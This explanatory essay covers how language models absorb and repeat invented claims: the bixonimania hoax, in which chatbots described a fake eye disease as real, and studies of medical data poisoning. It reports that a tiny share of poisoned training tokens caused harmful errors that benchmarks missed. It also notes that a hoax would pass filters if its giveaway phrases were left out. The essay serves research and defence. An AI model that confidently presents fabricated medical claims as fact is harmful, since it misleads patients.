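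For now, such models are more useful for studying language and for separating reasoning from memory. When the researchers rewrote everyday multiple-choice questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Some of the difference between old and modern models therefore comes from the style of the questions.

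### Disguising a famous discovery

Another approach is to give a modern model an old scientific dispute with the names removed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small test of this kind on a single open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. The model had to choose which of two theories was a reinterpretation, meaning a theory that makes the same predictions as the other with less structure. Einstein's special relativity, for example, explained the same measurements as Lorentz's theory without an ether.

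Each case had three versions, one with its real names, one with the names replaced, and one with the names replaced and the statistics removed. The model answered each version 12 times. Guessing would score 50%.

| Case | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Special relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
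| Two cases made up for the test | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that, on these cases, the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the theories. Relativity fits this explanation. They think the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) let the model recognize it even in disguise.

Recall explains the made-up cases less well. They have no history to recall, yet restoring the names raised the score from 25% to 83%. The names must have helped in some other way, perhaps because a meaningful word indicates what a quantity does in a theory. A person would also find a theory harder to judge if all its terms were arbitrary symbols.

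The test used only five cases and one fairly small model, so it is weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 can do. But it shows why a model's success on a famous discovery is poor evidence that the model could have made the discovery itself.

### Checking facts about the world

A proof checker can test millions of attempts with little computation, and it almost never accepts a wrong one. This makes it useful both for selecting training examples and for confirming discoveries later. Scientists rarely have a comparable tool. To test a new law of physics proposed by a model, they may have to build an instrument or wait for an eclipse.

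Researchers can use quicker tests in the meantime, but an empty answer can pass a poor test. The same team that disguised the theories examined a common test for simplified models of physical systems, which checks whether the current values of the simplified variables predict their future values. They tried a "model" that turns every state of the system into zero. Zero always stays zero, so its predictions were perfect, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed every time on a second test, which checked whether the model preserved any information about measurable quantities. A similar problem can arise in mathematics if a system weakens a failed conjecture until it is trivially true. A proof checker would accept the result, so people still need to check that the statement is worth proving.

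Language models are a poor substitute for the missing experiment. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into a kind of game in which a model proposes studies, receives their results and draws conclusions. Some of the results were plausible fakes, and when asked about the fakes on their own, many models were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. This isn't surprising, because a good fake may differ from the real result only in what happened in the laboratory. The models also did worse on papers published after their training data ended, which suggests that memory had helped with the older ones. The models tested were from 2025, such as GPT-5 and o3, and newer ones may do better at spotting results that conflict with known science.

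Invented data can still help in an empirical field if enough real measurements support it. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) first trained AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, on shapes that laboratories had measured. They then used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new version on a mixture of predicted and measured shapes. The new version was more accurate in a competition on proteins whose measured shapes had not yet been published and so could not have been in its training data.

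In particle physics, theory has sometimes come well before measurement. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives the example of the charm quark, which physicists proposed because certain unwanted effects would otherwise not cancel out. A language model could in principle make a similar argument from existing theory. Physicists did not accept that the charm quark existed until experiments in 1974 found a particle containing it.

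## Invented claims in chatbots that people use

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania. It was supposedly caused by blue light from screens and led to sore eyes and pink or darkened eyelids. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she wanted to show her students how a language model could turn a loose mention of a condition into a full-blown disease in its answers.

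In the laboratory experiments, researchers chose exactly what each model trained on, whereas Osmanovic Thunström could only put documents on the web and see what commercial chatbots did with them. That makes the case more realistic but much harder to interpret.

### The hoax and its spread

The name "bixonimania" first appeared in a blog post on 16 March 2024. Two preprints (research reports posted online without peer review) followed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April, describes a program that detects the condition from photographs and gives its frequency as roughly 1 in 90,000 people. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, describes a trial in which four weeks of blue light made people's eyelids pinker.

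Both preprints contain obvious signs of a hoax. The lead author is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser" and whose university doesn't exist. The first preprint includes the words "this entire paper is made up", and the second describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". Both list the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder.

A specialist would have noticed other problems. "Mania" is a psychiatric term. The second preprint reports results for Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the scale runs from I to VI. The "blue light" in both preprints has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red.

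Chatbots were describing bixonimania before either preprint was online. On 13 April, Microsoft's Bing Copilot called it an intriguing and relatively rare condition, according to To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in *Nature*, adds that Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light and that ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these responses answered questions that named bixonimania, and others answered questions about eyelid colour and blue light.

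Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They did not suggest bixonimania until she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

In November 2024, the invented condition bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, known as periorbital melanosis (POM). They called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". This claim fit their data, in which patients with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time and those with severe ones averaged 6.6 hours.

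*Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the retraction notice, which mentions three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease". The preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* on 10 April.

By then the chatbots' answers had become inconsistent. Tangermann recounts that in March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably a made-up or fringe label, and a few days later that it was real. After the *Nature* report came out, Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes for its article *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. None mentioned bixonimania, and when asked about it by name, all three answered that it wasn't a real disease.

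### Training or web search?

A chatbot can repeat an invented claim because its developer trained the model on documents that contain the claim, or because a web search added such documents to its prompt while it was answering.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to demonstrate the first route. She describes how developers train models on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but also mentions that chatbots now take in live information from the internet. The dates of the earliest answers fit the second route much better. Developers usually need months to collect data, train a model and test it before release, so a blog post from mid-March is very unlikely to have been in the training data of a chatbot answering on 13 April. Bing Copilot is also connected to a search engine.

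A third possibility is that the chatbots were guessing. When someone asks what bixonimania is, a model with no training data about it may invent a condition to fit the name. Copilot's answer began by agreeing that bixonimania "is indeed" an intriguing condition, as if replying to someone who had already described it. But guessing can't explain every answer. According to Straight Arrow News, one chatbot reported that the condition affected 1 in 90,000 people. The first preprint gives the same figure, which a model would be very unlikely to guess.

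The later answers are just as ambiguous. Retraining is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT's answer changed within days, but different wording, different search results or random variation could. Once *Nature* had exposed the hoax, any chatbot that searched for the name would find the exposure, so it could give the right answer without any change to the model. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* reports Google's explanation that the earlier answers came from older models, which may also be true.

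A fairly simple test could separate the routes. It needs an older model and a newer one, each with web search switched on and off:

| Training data ends | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | Only guesswork from the question | Guesswork and search |
| Well after May 2024 | Guesswork and training | All three |

The tester would ask each question many times and count only details that appear in the hoax documents, such as the figure of 1 in 90,000. The tester would also ask the same questions about invented diseases that nobody has published, to measure how readily each model treats an unfamiliar name as a real disease. FictionalQA needed a control group for a similar reason.

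Bixonimania is no longer suitable for testing whether models learn invented claims from training, because new training data will include reports of the hoax. Researchers could run a better experiment by inventing twenty harmless conditions, publishing a random ten, and then testing, with search off, models trained after publication. Any difference between the models' answers about the published and unpublished conditions would be due to training.

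How to correct a false claim depends on where the chatbot got it. If the chatbot found the claim by searching, correcting or removing the source page can change the answer almost at once. If the model learned it in training, the claim stays until the developer trains the model again.

How bad the failure looks also depends on whether the chatbot learned the claim in training or retrieved it through search. Slocum and colleagues found that warnings on training documents did little to stop a model from absorbing claims, except the most far-fetched ones, so jokes about the Starfleet Academy probably would not have helped much either. A chatbot that has just retrieved the whole preprint has "this entire paper is made up" in its prompt and should identify the paper as fake. But the first preprint's abstract contains no such remark, so if the search tool passed on only the abstract, the chatbot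 would not have received the most obvious sign.

The case shows that a handful of documents can get an invented disease into the answers of widely used chatbots, and into a journal. The published accounts don't include how many questions the team asked or how often the chatbots got them right, so we can't calculate a rate. The case is also weak evidence that any of these models learned the disease in training.

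### Medical falsehoods under more controlled conditions

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) provides better evidence about invented claims that enter a model through training. It found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to produce harmful medical errors. The affected models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores wouldn't have noticed anything wrong.

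For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that percentage would be 100 million tokens, while the two bixonimania preprints together contain fewer than 10,000. On the other hand, misinformation about a real treatment usually competes with true statements about it, and there were no true statements about bixonimania. The *Nature Medicine* result makes it plausible that false documents on the web could affect a large model, but it doesn't establish that two preprints and a couple of blog posts are enough.

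A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* from February 2026, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, put the false claims in the prompt instead. This is closer to the search route. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* lists three kinds of material:

- real hospital discharge summaries, each with one fabricated recommendation added
- common health myths collected from Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios

Mount Sinai says the study used nine leading models and more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center says it used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

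Overall, the models accepted the fabricated information about 32% of the time, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. For the discharge summaries, the figure was almost 47%. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted misinformation less often when it came from social media conversations.

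The discharge summaries and the Reddit posts differed in more than style. A common health myth has usually been refuted many times, and a model may have read many of those refutations, but nobody has refuted a recommendation that a researcher has just added to one patient's notes. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that clinical language makes a falsehood more convincing, an explanation Omar has also offered for bixonimania. Isolating the effect of style would require putting the same claim in both formats.

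The researchers came closer to this when they added different kinds of faulty argument to the false claims. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most kinds made the models less likely to accept a claim. The models apparently treated these arguments as a reason for suspicion. But in the pooled results, appeals to authority and slippery slopes, which warn that one step will lead to disaster, made the models more likely to accept a claim. Larger models tended to be harder to fool.

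### Recognizing a fact and stating it

The results of all these tests depend on how the tester words the question. "What is making my eyelids pink?" requires the model to name a disease, while "Could this be bixonimania?" requires only a yes or no. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) shows that models can learn and lose these two abilities, recall and recognition, at different times.

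The researchers invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. At each stage they asked the models to state the fact ("What is the cure?") and to verify it ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"). They also proposed wrong answers, so that a model couldn't do well by always agreeing.

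The models learned to verify the invented facts before they could state them. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level. A model may therefore confirm an invented claim that it would never bring up itself. This may partly explain why chatbots discussed bixonimania so readily when people asked about it by name, though web search might explain that too.

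In the last stage, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. The models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one when asked for the cure, but they accepted both when asked to verify them. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. None of the new sentences stated that the old cure was wrong, so the models had no direct training to reject it.

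Most real updates are like this. An article about a new chief executive rarely mentions that the previous one no longer has the job. Reports of the bixonimania hoax are an exception because they explicitly deny that the disease exists. Models trained on them may therefore do better than this experiment suggests.

#### Basketball scores and pop charts

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced with stronger models. They couldn't control what these models were trained on, so they used real facts that people write about more or less often: stock market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least-covered facts, the models could neither state nor verify the answer. For facts with somewhat more coverage, they could verify the answer better than they could state it,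 and for the most-covered facts they could do both.

Results for basketball games from around 2013 were in the middle. GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two friends disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each score separately. If the two answers are independent, the model will accept only the correct score about 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2% of the time, both 10% of the time, and neither 18% of the time.

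To look for the multi-verse state, the researchers used the weekly Billboard Hot 100 song chart. They asked models whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week, when it had really held that position at least a week earlier or later. The models rejected these false statements less often than ones that named a random song from the top ten, and the difference was greatest for songs that were off by a single week. This is consistent with models retaining outdated answers, but a model that remembers dates imprecisely would make the same mistakes. Outdated facts also can't explain why Gemini 3 Flash confused later weeks with the right one about as much as it did earlier weeks.

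### Asking a model to check itself

These figures suggest that asking a model to verify its answers can help filter out wrong ones. Out of 100 basketball games from that period, GPT 5.4 gives the right score for 50. When asked to verify its answers, it should accept 40 of the 50 right ones and 6 of the 50 wrong ones. Of the 46 accepted answers, 40 are right, or 87%, compared with 50% before the check.

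That calculation assumes that the model rejects its own mistakes as readily as mistakes the researchers proposed. It probably rejects its own less readily, because they are answers to which it already gave a high probability.

Whether the check is worth making also depends on how often the proposed answer is wrong. Davidson and colleagues score verification as

score = (1 − α) × Pr(accepts a right answer) + α × Pr(rejects a wrong answer)

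where α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. Someone who accepts everything scores 1 − α. If half the answers are wrong, GPT 5.4 scores 0.84 on the basketball games, far better than the 0.5 from accepting everything. If only one in ten is wrong, it scores 0.81, and accepting everything scores 0.9. A user who is usually right about basketball would be better off not asking.

Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' overall accuracy. It made the GPT models more likely to accept statements, right or wrong, and the Gemini models less likely to. The smallest GPT model sensibly declined to state most of the less-covered facts, since it knew hardly any of them, but it was less cautious when asked to verify them.

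Asking a model to check itself helps least when it has learned an invented claim as fact. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents usually missed the falsehood when asked to find it, unless it was egregious. A model asked "Are you sure?" about bixonimania answers from the same parameters or search results as before. Training on false or unfamiliar facts can also make a model more likely to accept other invented names and to hallucinate about familiar things, so it may be worse at checking claims than it was before the training.

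A second chatbot is a better checker, but it isn't independent of the first. On questions about stock prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but they both failed on the same question more than twice as often as expected by chance. Several chatbots that describe bixonimania after finding the same preprint count as only one source, like the thousand essays based on one geologist's report.

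### Judging a confident answer

A chatbot can confidently state a condition's cause, prevalence and treatment whether it learned the details in training, just looked them up or made them up. The figure "one in 90,000" looks like a survey result, but its only basis was a sentence that somebody invented. It would be credible if it came from researchers who had examined patients, but a reader can't tell from the answer's wording whether such a source exists.

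When a chatbot displays its sources, readers can check them. *Cureus* displayed its sources too, and the hoax still got through peer review, so references help only if somebody reads them. Research on displaying sources mostly describes which ones chatbots cite, not whether displaying them prevents errors. For example, *Readability and Citation Sources of ChatGPT-Generated Responses to Lymphoma-Related Health Questions* found that most answers included references, mainly to government and institutional pages, but that the text was often much too difficult for many patients. The paper also mentions earlier reports of broken links and fabricated references.

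Outside checks have the best measured results. Alber and colleagues compared models' medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and symptoms, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This check would probably have flagged bixonimania, since no such database would list it, but it would also flag a real disease that doctors had only just described. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, explicitly asking models to look for faulty arguments generally helped them find more, though the improvement varied between models. Web search has mixed effects as a check. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, accurate search results weakened models' false beliefs, but false results weakened true beliefs about as much.

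There is less evidence on filtering training data. Osmanovic Thunström had expected some kind of filter to remove the preprints and was surprised when they turned up in answers, but if the chatbots found them by searching, her experiment didn't test the filters. Even a crude filter could have removed a document that contains the words "this entire paper is made up", but someone who wanted people to believe in the disease would have left those words out.
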